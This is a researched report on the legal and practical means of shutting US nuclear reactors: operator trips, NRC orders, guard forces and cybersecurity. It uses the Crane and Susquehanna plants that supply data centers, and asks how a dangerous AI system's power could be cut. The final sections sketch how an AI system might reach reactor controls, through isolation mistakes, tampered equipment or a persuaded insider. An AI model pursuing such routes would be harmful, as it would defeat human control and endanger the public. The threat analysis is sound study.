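Labor disputes have not given operators much power to stop plants. In June 2012, Entergy locked out about 240 union workers at its Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts after contract talks broke down. It ran the reactor with managers and replacement staff for about a month, until the two sides settled. Senior operators are often supervisors outside the union, which makes it easier to replace union workers. Under the NRC's procedures for strikes, inspectors check that the company has enough qualified people, but the agency does not take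 sides. Pilgrim had only one reactor, and a longer dispute would have put more strain on the replacements.

The COVID-19 pandemic threatened to cause an unintended shortage of operators. In March 2020, the NRC offered plants temporary exemptions from the working-hour limits, which let an operator work up to 86 hours in a week, with at least six days off in any 30. On 12-hour shifts, an operator could work 24 shifts in 30 days, an average of about 67 hours a week, so 13 people could have filled Susquehanna's five posts instead of 16. Some plants also prepared to house their operators on site. No US reactor had to close for lack of operators.

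The legal test for an exemption from the operator licensing rules is fairly broad. The NRC can grant one if it is lawful, will not endanger life or property and is otherwise in the public interest. During a power shortage, keeping a large reactor running would probably be in the public interest. A shortage of operators is therefore unlikely to stop a plant when both the company and the NRC want it to keep running.

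### How a person becomes an operator

Operators are hard to replace mainly because training takes so long. A candidate usually spends 18 months to two years in the company's program, first in the classroom and then on the simulator and on shift with a licensed crew. Many candidates have already worked for years as equipment operators at the plant or on naval reactors.

The written examination draws its questions from 14 subjects, from the physics of the chain reaction to the plant's emergency procedures. Candidates for a senior license are tested on seven more, including the limits in the plant's license and how to choose a procedure in an emergency. The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and a session on the simulator, where examiners can stage failures too dangerous to cause in a real reactor. Companies may write the examinations, but the NRC must approve them.

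A candidate who fails may apply again after two months. After a second failure the wait is six months, and after a third it is two years. Those who pass must take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination as part of a requalification program that lasts no more than two years. The license lasts six years, or until the job ends if that comes first.

A license covers only the plant named in it and only the controls it lists, so a company with several plants can't freely move operators between them. A Susquehanna operator would have to learn a different type of reactor to work at Crane. Constellation's operators at other plants would also need retraining, because Crane is the company's only Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The NRC can waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but that person must still learn the new plant's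 procedures.

This gives operators some bargaining power as a group, but an individual operator is more vulnerable. The license to operate the controls expires when its holder leaves the company or when the company decides that the person no longer needs it.

### Crane's new crews

Crane lost all its operators after its reactor closed in September 2019. The remaining staff stopped maintaining the control room simulator and used some of its parts elsewhere. By February 2025, Constellation was training operators again and had hired more than 200 people for the restart. By that September, the plant had 500 full-time employees and was nearly 80 percent staffed, according to Constellation's *One Year Later*, which announced a second class of operators for early 2026.

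The NRC inspected the simulator between July and December 2025. Its inspection report, *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026), records that the station had no licensed operators or approved operating procedures at the time. The class in training had not yet reached the simulator phase. Inspectors reviewed how the simulator reproduced steady operation at three power levels, 11 kinds of sudden change and three past events, and found no significant problems.

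They could not finish comparing the simulator with the real control room, however, because workers had restored the simulator faster than the control room. Constellation had modeled the simulator on the plant as it stood in January 2018, using photographs of the old control room, and had to write a new procedure for keeping the two consistent until the restart. An operator who practices on a panel that differs from the real one may reach for the wrong switch in an emergency.

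The NRC scheduled the examinations for August 2026. Its approval letter, *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center, Unit 1* (Elkhiamy, 2026), cleared Constellation to give the written part in the week of August 10 and assigned the operating test to NRC staff. That was about 18 months after Constellation reported that training was under way. On September 28, permission to restart the reactor was still only a proposal, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

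A plant can train a class of operators and still not have enough who pass the licensing exam. At Palisades, the Michigan plant that Holtec is trying to reopen, nine of 15 candidates failed their initial examination in July and August 2026, and the NRC licensed the other six. These results come from nuclear-news' *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times article. Most classes do far better, but at that pass rate, a plant like Crane that needed 13 operators would have to train 33 people.

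### Tripping the reactor by hand

One operator can trip a reactor in a second or two. At Crane, the operator uses a manual trip switch on the main console. At Susquehanna, the operator presses buttons for both halves of the protection system and turns a switch to its shutdown position. Once the control rods start to move, nobody can reverse them before they reach the core.

From memory, the crew checks that the rods are fully in and the reactor's power is falling, then that the turbine has stopped and the safety equipment has electricity. They then follow written emergency procedures to keep water flowing and carry away the decay heat. The NRC's inspectors reviewed 11 tests on Crane's simulator, including a manual trip.

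An operator does not need a supervisor's permission to shut the reactor down. An industry standard that the NRC endorsed in the 1970s, and that many plants still follow, gives this authority to the operator at the controls. It applies when the operator judges that the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, or when a reading has passed its trip point and the automatic system has failed to act, as happened at Salem in 1983. Training encourages operators to trip the reactor if they are in doubt about its condition.

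Operators have much more power to stop the reactor than to keep it stopped. The company must report an unplanned trip to the NRC within four hours. It must also find the cause and satisfy itself that the reactor can run safely. A senior operator must be on site during the recovery. If nothing is broken, the plant can often return to service within a few days. An operator who tripped a healthy reactor would probably not be on the shift that restarted it.

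PJM's dispatchers cannot override a trip, because they have no connection to the control rods. They can ask the plant for more or less power, and the plant's staff decide how to comply. Grid reliability standards let a plant refuse an instruction that would violate safety or regulatory requirements. A remote signal that changed the reactor's power without a licensed person's involvement would conflict with paragraphs (i) and (j) of the staffing rule. The dispatchers can disconnect the plant from the grid with the transmission company's help, but this would make a trip more likely.

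Customers such as Amazon and Microsoft can only complain about lost power or claim whatever compensation their contracts provide. The owner's executives can't lawfully order an operator at the controls to keep a reactor running unless they hold a senior operator's license for the plant.

Employers can still put ordinary workplace pressure on operators. Nuclear-news reports that in October 2026 the NRC told Holtec to fix a "chilled work environment" at Palisades, where some staff hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Holtec, which has never run a nuclear plant before, is contractually required to start supplying power by March 2027 and denies having rushed the restart. The warning suggests that an operator's legal authority could be less effective at a plant where staff are afraid of their managers, though it does not show that anyone stopped an operator from tripping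 a reactor.

Federal law forbids companies from punishing workers who raise nuclear safety concerns. This protects an operator who trips a reactor because of a suspected leak, even if the leak turns out to be minor, but is unlikely to protect one who trips it because of what a customer's computers are doing.

### What operators may not decide

Operators may use the controls only for the purposes that their license and the plant's procedures allow. Section 236 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly interrupt a reactor's normal operation through unauthorized use of its controls. A court would have to decide whether this covers a licensed operator who deliberately trips a reactor that is working normally to cut off a data center. The operator would risk conviction and would almost certainly be fired.

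Operators also lack the information to make such a decision well. Their instruments show temperatures, pressures, water levels and neutron counts, and may show how much power the plant is sending out. They cannot show whether a data center is using that power to train a dangerous AI system or to store family photographs.

If someone telephoned Susquehanna's control room and said that an AI system on the Amazon campus was out of control, the crew would have no procedure for judging the claim and no quick way to check it. They would probably call the shift manager and plant security and leave the reactors running. That would be reasonable, because the call could be a hoax, and tripping the reactors would stress the plant and the grid without shutting down a grid-connected campus.

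The answer would be different if the AI system had broken into the plant's computers and the crew could no longer trust their instruments. They would then have a nuclear safety reason to trip the reactors at once, without asking anyone.

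## NRC orders: how the regulator can shut a plant and keep it shut

The NRC takes much longer than an operator to stop a reactor. Two of its quickest shutdown orders took five and seven days to prepare and gave the companies another 36 to 48 hours to comply. But a plant under such an order cannot restart until the agency agrees, which has taken from ten weeks to more than six years.

### Where the power comes from

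The NRC is headed by the Commission, a group of up to five presidential appointees. Section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the Commission issue orders on the possession and use of nuclear material that it considers necessary or desirable to promote the common defense and security, protect health, or minimize danger to life or property. Under section 186, it may revoke a license if the company lied in its application, ran the plant in violation of its license, or broke the agency's rules. It may also do so if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the license.

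Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, an NRC order must state either the company's violations or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify the action. The NRC can therefore shut a plant whose owner has done nothing wrong. The company has 20 days to answer under oath and may demand a hearing.

An immediately effective order binds the company before any hearing. The NRC can issue one only if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was willful. The commissioners usually leave these orders to senior staff. The director of the reactor office signed the 1979 orders described below, and the agency's top staff official signed the 1987 one. The chair can issue orders alone in an emergency at a particular plant, under a reorganization that followed the Three Mile Island accident.

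A company can ask an NRC hearing officer to set aside the immediate effect, but it has to work within tight limits:

- It must offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The NRC staff must then persuade the officer that they have adequate evidence, a standard close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.
- The staff have five days to reply, and neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents.
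- The officer may not suspend the order while considering the request. Even if the officer rules for the company, the order stays in force until the commissioners act.

The reactor therefore stays off while the agency resolves the dispute. A federal appeals court could suspend the order sooner, but the company would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm.

An order that takes effect immediately can harm people who turn out to have a good defense. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the rule that settled who has to prove what in these challenges, begins with the case of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In January 2006, the NRC barred Geisen from nuclear work for five years, effective at once. A licensing board overturned the ban in 2009, after he had served more than three years of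 it, and the commissioners upheld the board's decision in 2010.

A company that ignored an order would face fines of more than $300,000 per violation per day, a court injunction and possibly prosecution. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant, so it would find out quickly.

Members of the public can ask for an order too, but they can't count on a fast answer. On March 29, 1979, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania group petitioned the NRC to suspend the license of every pressurized-water reactor in the country. The NRC acknowledged the petition almost eight months later, in a letter dated November 23, *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979), and promised a decision "within a reasonable time."

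### Why most shutdowns are voluntary

The NRC can often get a reactor shut without an order. One of its milder tools is a demand for information, which a company must answer in writing and under oath. The demand can require the company to explain why the NRC should not suspend the plant's license. *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (Chilk, 1990) records the commissioners' unanimous view that such a demand need not come with a right to a hearing. A demand does not stop the reactor, but the company's answer may give the NRC evidence for a shutdown order.

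The NRC can also send a confirmatory action letter, which records what a company has agreed to do. The letter has less legal force than an order, but the NRC will probably issue an order if the company breaks its word. In January 2012, a steam generator tube leaked at San Onofre in California, and the operators shut the reactor down. The plant's other reactor was already off for refueling. That March, the NRC sent a letter confirming that the company would not restart either reactor without the NRC's permission. Neither ran again, and the company retired the plant in June 2013.

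A company that agrees to shut down voluntarily can choose a convenient date, avoid a formal finding that its plant is unsafe and keep some influence over the conditions for restarting. The plant's license may require a shutdown anyway, as it does after a long loss of offsite power. The NRC also benefits, because it doesn't have to prove its case.

A voluntary shutdown can also become permanent without the NRC revoking a license. NRC engineers found that Yankee Rowe, a plant in Massachusetts, might not meet safety requirements. The owner tried for a year to convince the agency that the plant met them, then retired it after 31 years of operation (Lochbaum, 2018, *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*).

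When the NRC relies on agreement, the company can bargain over the date. This is a minor problem when the danger is remote, but it was a serious one at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had an order ready and did not use it.

### The piping orders of March 1979

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had miscalculated how the pipes would behave in an earthquake. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Devanney's *without regard to economic and social*, a critical account of nuclear regulation, gives their combined capacity as about 4,025 megawatts. That is about 1.6 times Susquehanna's output.

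NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traces the error to a program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used at all five. An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically, and each motion puts a load on it. The program added the loads with their plus and minus signs, so opposite loads could cancel out. Loads of +10 and −8 came to 2. Engineers should have added the sizes of the loads, which gives 18, or taken the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 12.8. Some pipes could therefore have been much more likely to fail in an earthquake than the calculations suggested.

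The problem first came up the previous October, when Stone & Webster was correcting the weight of some valves at Beaver Valley. An NRC inspector visited the plant within days of the company's report, according to the chronology the agency sent to Congress (NRC, 1979). The inspector asked how anyone could be sure that the error was limited to six points, one safety system and one plant. In December, the owner reported that it had completed the correction. The NRC staff kept asking, and on March 8 they learned about the faulty addition.

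Beaver Valley's owner shut down the reactor on March 9, without waiting for an order. NRC staff telephoned FitzPatrick's owner that day and again on Sunday, March 11, while colleagues went through the calculations at Stone & Webster's offices in Boston. On March 13, Harold Denton, the director of the NRC's reactor office, signed the orders. FitzPatrick's order required the plant to reach cold shutdown within 48 hours and stay there until further order (Denton, 1979).

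The engineering firm's witnesses told Congress that the NRC could have chosen lower power, an earthquake watch or extra staff instead of a shutdown. The agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, rejected all three in the letter that accompanied the chronology. He argued that running at lower power would not have reduced the temperature and pressure in the pipes, and that an earthquake watch would have been useless because nobody could forecast earthquakes. He also argued that extra staff would have added little, since the operators on duty could already trip the reactor by hand.

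The NRC let Maine Yankee restart on May 24, after 72 days (NRC, 1979). It didn't lift the order for at least one other unit until August. That month, it let one reactor start up with 381 pipe supports still to be analyzed, provided that the owner finished within 60 days (NRC, 1979).

Some people wanted Maine Yankee to stay shut for other reasons, including an evacuation plan they considered inadequate. The NRC answered that the order concerned the piping calculations. Once the owner had dealt with them, the agency would allow a restart unless another safety problem was serious enough to justify a shutdown by itself. The NRC therefore can't easily use an old order to keep a plant shut for a new reason, such as pausing a data center.

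### Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 to 1985

The reactor now called Crane, then Unit 1, was near the end of a refueling outage when the reactor beside it melted down in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged, but on July 2 the NRC ordered it to stay shut until further order. In August, the NRC said hearings would have to be held before it could restart.

The hearings were meant to examine changes the accident had shown were needed, but new problems kept appearing. Operators had cheated on licensing exams. Workers found thousands of damaged tubes in the steam generators. Investigators also looked into whether staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak measurements before the accident, and the company that had run the unit pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 1984. By then the NRC had to consider whether it could trust the management as well as whether the equipment was safe.

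In a nonbinding vote in 1982, residents of three nearby counties opposed the restart by about two to one. A residents' group argued that the NRC also had to study the psychological harm of reopening the plant. The group won in the appeals court, but in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that federal environmental law did not require the study.

The commissioners voted four to one on May 29, 1985, to allow the restart. Opponents obtained a court stay, which lasted until the Supreme Court refused to extend it on October 2. Operators started the reactor the next day, six years and three months after the order. No other NRC shutdown order described here lasted nearly as long, and the reactor had nothing physically wrong with it when the order was issued.

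### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. An investigator interviewed people through the weekend. Stello, then the agency's top staff official, praised the work in a memo and wrote that the interviews had established an immediate health and safety concern.

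Victor Stello signed the order on March 31. It gave the company 36 hours to shut Unit 3, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already off for refueling. The order was based on the finding that the NRC "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. The order included no claim that either reactor was about to fail. Stello wrote that the company knew or should have known about its staff's behavior and had not corrected it.

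The NRC can meet this test fairly easily, because doubts about the people who run a plant may be enough. The company then has a hard time satisfying it, because even though a broken pump has a known repair, the company can't prove in a few weeks that its managers have changed.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown like this. In practice, the agency approved a plan of corrective action, inspected the plant several times and held public meetings before deciding. The commissioners voted three to zero to lift the order on April 17, 1989, just over two years after Stello signed it. They still required the company to complete a list of technical tasks before the plant went to full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989).

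The NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the operator fines were the first civil penalties the NRC had sought against individual operators.

### Davis-Besse, 2001

On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked owners of pressurized-water reactors about cracks in the nozzles that carry control rod drives through the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors had found such cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The agency wanted the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling outage at the end of March 2002.

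NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31, then accepted a compromise in which FirstEnergy moved its outage up to February 16. In early March, workers inspecting the nozzles found a football-sized hole in the lid, where boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant in.

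The NRC's inspector general found that the staff had given considerable weight to what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The inspector general also thought that the agency had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although it had closed Peach Bottom for lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The agency's chairman disputed the criticism. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole, and FirstEnergy had given the agency misleading information about past inspections of the lid. But an order requiring a shutdown by December 31 would have prevented almost seven weeks of operation with a badly weakened vessel.

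Once the plant was shut, the NRC acted much more firmly. Under a confirmatory action letter, FirstEnergy replaced the lid and many of its managers, and it could not restart the plant until the NRC agreed in March 2004.

### Crane: a plant that needs permission

After an ordinary trip, a company can usually restart its reactor without asking the NRC. It needs the NRC's consent if the agency ordered the shutdown or if the company has given up its right to operate, as Crane's owner did. The owner certified in 2017 that it would close the reactor for good and in September 2019 that it had removed the fuel. Once the NRC received both certifications, the license no longer allowed anyone to run the reactor or put fuel in it.

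NRC regulations contain no procedure for returning a permanently shut plant to operation. The NRC acknowledged this in 2021 but noted that no law forbade it. In 2025, it approved Palisades' return to operation, which Holtec says was the first such approval for a permanently shut US plant.

Constellation is asking the NRC to let it withdraw the two certifications and to restore the old operating license with its technical specifications, emergency plan and security plan. In February 2026, the NRC accepted the requests for detailed review and gave the public a chance to request a hearing. It said accepting the requests did not mean it would approve them.

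| Step | Last known status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permission to receive and store new fuel | Approved July 1, 2026 |
| Environmental review | Finished in September 2026, with a finding of no significant impact |
| Exemption allowing Constellation to withdraw its certifications | Requested November 2024; no approval known |
| Operating license and technical specifications | Requested July 2025; no approval known |
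| Emergency plan | Requested October 2025; no approval known; exercise planned for February 2027 |
| Security plan | Requested October 2025; no approval known |

The fuel approval took just over a year and covers only storage. *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center Issuance of Amendment No. 307* (Ballard, 2026) lists the conditions for Constellation, including how much boron the storage pool water must contain and which 12 places in the storage vault must stay empty to prevent a chain reaction. The accompanying safety evaluation repeats that the license still does not allow the plant to operate.

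*Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*, by Moore, Constellation's licensing lead for the restart, lists the remaining steps in order. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must watch an emergency exercise, and the NRC must inspect the restored security arrangements. Constellation then sends a letter stating that the plant is ready. If the NRC approves the requests as a group, the company can withdraw its certifications and load fuel. The exercise is planned for February 2027, so full approval before the end of 2026 would be surprising.

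Constellation's chief executive expects a restart in the second half of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) reports that NRC officials gave a slightly earlier estimate of mid-2027 at a public meeting in July.

Until the NRC approves the requests, it can keep Crane shut without evidence of danger. Constellation has to show that the plant is ready, and if it fails to, the plant stays shut. But the agency could not refuse arbitrarily, because Constellation could demand a hearing on a refusal and then go to court. The federal government has also lent Constellation $1 billion for the project. The Energy Department office that made the loan worked with the NRC on the environmental review, World Nuclear News reported.

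### Could the NRC act because of a customer's computers?

The NRC could fairly clearly order a shutdown on ordinary safety grounds if an AI system had broken into a plant's control or safety systems, because that would endanger the reactor itself. It might also be able to order one if computers at a neighboring data center were attacking the grid that supplies the plant's offsite power. A data center connected directly to the plant could also give the NRC a reason to act if its changes in demand threatened the plant's electrical equipment.

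It is harder to say whether the NRC could order a perfectly functioning reactor to shut down because its customer is training an AI system that officials consider dangerous. Nobody is known to have tested this in court.

The best argument for the NRC's authority starts with the text of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 161 refers to danger to life or property without limiting it to danger from radiation. The agency may not grant a reactor license that would be "inimical to the common defense and security," and section 186 lets it revoke a license on grounds that would have justified refusing it. If a plant were knowingly supplying a system that was attacking the country, an NRC lawyer could argue that the agency may revoke its license on that basis. The regulation on orders also allows the agency to rely on "other facts" besides violations and hazards.

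The arguments on the other side are stronger. Section 161 covers the possession and use of nuclear material, but a data center uses only the plant's electricity, which is the same as electricity from gas. In the 1960s, the NRC's predecessor interpreted "common defense and security" to mean mainly keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands, preventing foreign control of plants and having enough material for defense. A federal appeals court accepted a narrow reading in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

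Later decisions have made a broad reading harder to defend. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. A power to decide which computers may run on nuclear electricity would be new and important, and Congress never mentioned it in the Act. A broad reading is even harder to defend for Crane, because its license was issued under section 104b, which requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation it needs to meet its obligations.

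The NRC would also struggle to find the evidence. Its inspectors know about plant equipment, not AI training, so they would have to rely on intelligence agencies or the AI company's own staff.

An order based only on what the data center's computers were doing would therefore probably fail in court. But if the NRC's chair or senior staff made the order immediately effective, the reactor would have to stop while the company looked for a judge willing to suspend the order, which might take days or weeks.

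### Section 108: war and national emergency

Section 108 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, gives the NRC broader powers "whenever the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists." The NRC may then suspend any license if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It may also take back nuclear fuel, order a plant to operate, or send people in to run it, and the government must pay the owner fair compensation for the fuel or the use of the plant.

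Section 108 would be a much better basis for stopping a reactor because of a customer's AI system. It doesn't require a violation or a fault in the plant, and it leaves the decision to the NRC's judgment. Courts also tend to defer to the government in wartime. The owner could still argue that the customer's computers don't affect "the common defense and security" as the Act uses the phrase, but a declaration by Congress that named AI as the emergency would largely rebut that argument.

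A president's declaration is not enough to invoke section 108. Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies under other laws, while Congress has not declared war since 1942. If an AI system were dangerous enough to justify using section 108, both houses would have to agree that it was before the NRC could act under it. They could do so in a day, but that might be too late.

The government can also use section 108 to order reactors to keep running, and it might do so in a war if it considered AI data centers essential.

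### Pressure to keep plants running

The Energy Department has its own emergency authority, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, to order a plant to generate electricity during a war, a shortage or a sudden rise in demand. It used this authority to keep the Eddystone units open.

The department is not known to have used section 202(c) to keep a reactor running against the NRC's wishes, and such an order would have a weak legal basis. The section protects companies that break environmental rules while obeying an emergency order, but it does not mention nuclear safety rules, and a company would still need a valid NRC license to operate. Section 202(c) could make more difference in a voluntary shutdown. If a company agreed to stop a healthy reactor because of worries about its customer's computers, the department could order the company to keep generating.

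The White House can also influence the NRC directly. Congress made the agency an independent commission, and a president may remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations to the White House and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. That June, he fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of the permitted grounds. He replaced the agency's chair in January 2026, and a month later the article "How the NRC lost its independence" appeared in E&E News, which covers energy policy.

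These changes could help a president block a shutdown or bring one about. A president who wanted an AI project to continue could pressure or replace the chair to prevent an order, while one who wanted it stopped could push the agency to adopt the broad reading of "common defense and security," at least until a court rejected that reading. In both cases the White House, rather than the NRC's engineers, would in practice make the decision.

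Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, is meant to make the NRC faster and less demanding. It gives the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and one year to decide whether existing ones can keep running. It also calls for staff cuts, rewritten regulations and less burdensome inspections. The final rules were due by November 2026. The agency had adopted Part 53 in March and the rule on test data in October, but the 553-page licensing overhaul was still a proposal in July. Patel said the overhaul may be the NRC's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

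The NRC kept its power to shut a plant under all the adopted changes described here. In March 2026 it amended its regulation on orders, extending the procedure to reactors licensed under Part 53. The July 2026 text of the regulation still allowed orders that take effect immediately, on the same grounds as before.

The NRC has also proposed changing how it imposes new requirements on existing plants, a practice called backfitting. Under the present rule, the agency must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and be worth its cost. It doesn't have to show this if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules. A stricter test could make it harder to order improvements at Susquehanna. It would probably affect emergency shutdowns less, because they suspend operation instead of adding equipment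 and would normally be justified by adequate protection. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

A proposal by NRC staff to cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent could matter more. The NRC would keep its legal powers, but it needs adequate evidence to issue an immediately effective order, and inspectors are one of the main sources of that evidence. Inspectors don't find everything. A tip exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and nobody from the NRC found the hole at Davis-Besse. But at Beaver Valley, after the company had reported the problem as fixed, inspectors' questions helped show that four other reactors had it too.

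## Security forces: whom they protect and from what

The guards at a nuclear plant protect the reactor and its spent fuel from people who might cause a release of radiation. They have no duty to protect a neighboring data center or to keep it supplied with electricity. But they keep unauthorized people away from the controls, so they would stop outsiders who broke in to shut down the reactor, even for a good reason.

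### The zones and their gates

The main security rule is section 73.55 of the NRC's regulations, which eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* gives as it stood in July 2026. It covers three zones, one inside another:

- The owner-controlled area is the company's land around the plant. The company must build whatever barriers its defense needs there, including ones that keep a truck bomb at a safe distance.
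- The protected area lies inside a guarded perimeter with intrusion detectors and cameras. The company must check the identity and authorization of everyone who enters, and search almost all of them. The person who controls the last gate works inside a bullet-resisting structure.
- Vital areas are locked zones within the protected area. They include the control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station.

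Staff in two separate alarm stations watch the detectors around the clock. Staff in one station cannot switch off a detector or unlock a door to the inner zones without the agreement of staff in the other, so an intruder could not get in by bribing or threatening people in just one station.

Amazon's campus beside Susquehanna is outside the plant's protected area, and Amazon controls who enters the campus. Working there does not give anyone the right to enter the plant, and police with a warrant to search the data center would not have to pass the plant's guards. These access issues don't arise at Crane, because Microsoft's data centers are elsewhere on the grid.

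The NRC also requires an exclusion area around each reactor, where the plant operator must have authority over all activities and be able to remove people and property. If part of a data center stood inside this area, the operator could order its staff out during a radiation emergency. Whether the operator could also object to what the computers were doing would probably depend on its land agreement with the data center company.

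### What the guards must be ready for

Section 73.55 requires a plant's defenses to prevent "significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage." They must work against the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The public outline includes trained attackers in several teams, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret. Another regulation exempts companies from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, which are the government's responsibility.

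Each company works out how many armed responders its defense needs, but it must have at least ten. Armed responders are guards whose assigned duty is to stop an attack. They must be inside the protected area at all times and may not have other duties that could interfere. Additional armed officers can support them.

Staffing ten guard posts around the clock takes 1,680 hours of work a week. At the long-run limit of 54 hours a week per person, the company needs at least 32 guards, twice the number of people it needs for Susquehanna's five licensed control room posts. Most plants employ far more guards.

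These requirements were a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) lists the orders that preceded the rule, including three from 2003 on access to plants, guard training and a revised design basis threat. The 2009 rule made many of the new measures permanent. The older regulation normally required ten armed responders, but the NRC could approve as few as five.

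The company must train its armed guards to use enough force to counter the force they face. Guards may use deadly force if they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others, or when state or federal law otherwise allows it.

A reactor can keep running while an intruder is inside the plant. On February 7, 1993, a man drove a station wagon through a gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building of Unit 1, now called Crane. Guards took about four hours to find him, and the reactor kept running. The NRC later required plants to install stronger vehicle barriers.

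If a group tried to force its way into Susquehanna's control room to stop an AI system the plant supplies, the guards would treat its members as attackers. Tripping the reactor would not itself release radiation, but the guards could not know that the group intended nothing more. They would respond the same way to a group trying to stop the operators from tripping the reactor, so they also protect the operators' ability to shut it down.

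The guards work for the company or its security contractor. The NRC can tell the company to move to a higher threat level, but it does not command the guards. Guards are not allowed to trip the reactor themselves. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve suspending security measures that interfere with protecting the public, such as a locked gate that is delaying firefighters.

### When guard posts go unfilled

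If too few guards are available, the company must follow a procedure to restore the armed force to the number in its security plan. If security equipment fails, the company must provide equal protection by other means within the time limits in the plan. For example, the company might post a guard in place of a failed camera.

Section 73.55 does not require the company to shut down the reactor when guards are missing. The NRC could order a shutdown if the plant were poorly protected, but the company would first call in off-duty guards, borrow staff from other plants or ask for temporary relief from the rule. A guards' strike would therefore not reliably stop a reactor.

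The NRC also seems to see guards as less essential to a reactor's operation than operators. In 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty. In 2007, a guard's videos showed other guards asleep there. The NRC sent inspectors and later proposed a $65,000 fine, but it let both reactors keep running.

### Screening and insiders

An insider with a badge can get past most of the barriers. Before a company lets people into the protected area without an escort, it must check their identity, work history, credit history and criminal record, and give them a psychological assessment. It must also test them for drugs and alcohol, and their supervisors and coworkers must report worrying behavior. A shared industry database helps other plants keep out anyone who has lost access.

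Access to vital areas is more restricted. A manager must approve the list of people who may enter each area and reapprove it at least every 31 days. If the company receives credible information about a threat, it must apply a two-person rule so that nobody is alone in a vital area.

The company can remove an operator from the control room by canceling their badge, without waiting for the NRC to act on their license. An operator who talked about tripping the reactor to stop an AI system would probably lose access quickly. But if the operator said nothing beforehand, neither screening nor guards could do much to prevent the trip, because tripping the reactor takes only a second or two.

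### Keeping the controls off outside networks

Guards cannot stop an attack that arrives through a computer network. Section 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the company to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyberattacks up to the level of the design basis threat. The requirement also covers supporting equipment whose failure would harm those functions.

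The rule does not require every computer at a plant to be offline. Companies use NRC and industry guidance to write cybersecurity plans, which the NRC approves. Under the usual plan, the most important systems either have no connection to outside networks or send data out through a one-way device called a data diode, which has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. Readings can travel from the reactor to the company's offices, but no command can come back through it. The plan must also control the laptops and memory sticks that technicians carry in, because these bypass the diode.

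In January 2003, before the rule existed, the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse plant's network through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. The worm disabled a display of safety readings for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators had other instruments.

The power line between Susquehanna and Amazon's campus does not connect the campus's computers to the reactor's controls. Google's AI agents at Constellation could study readings that come out through a one-way device, but they could not use it to send commands back. To reach the controls, an AI system would have to find a mistake in how they are isolated, compromise equipment before delivery or persuade someone inside the plant to help.

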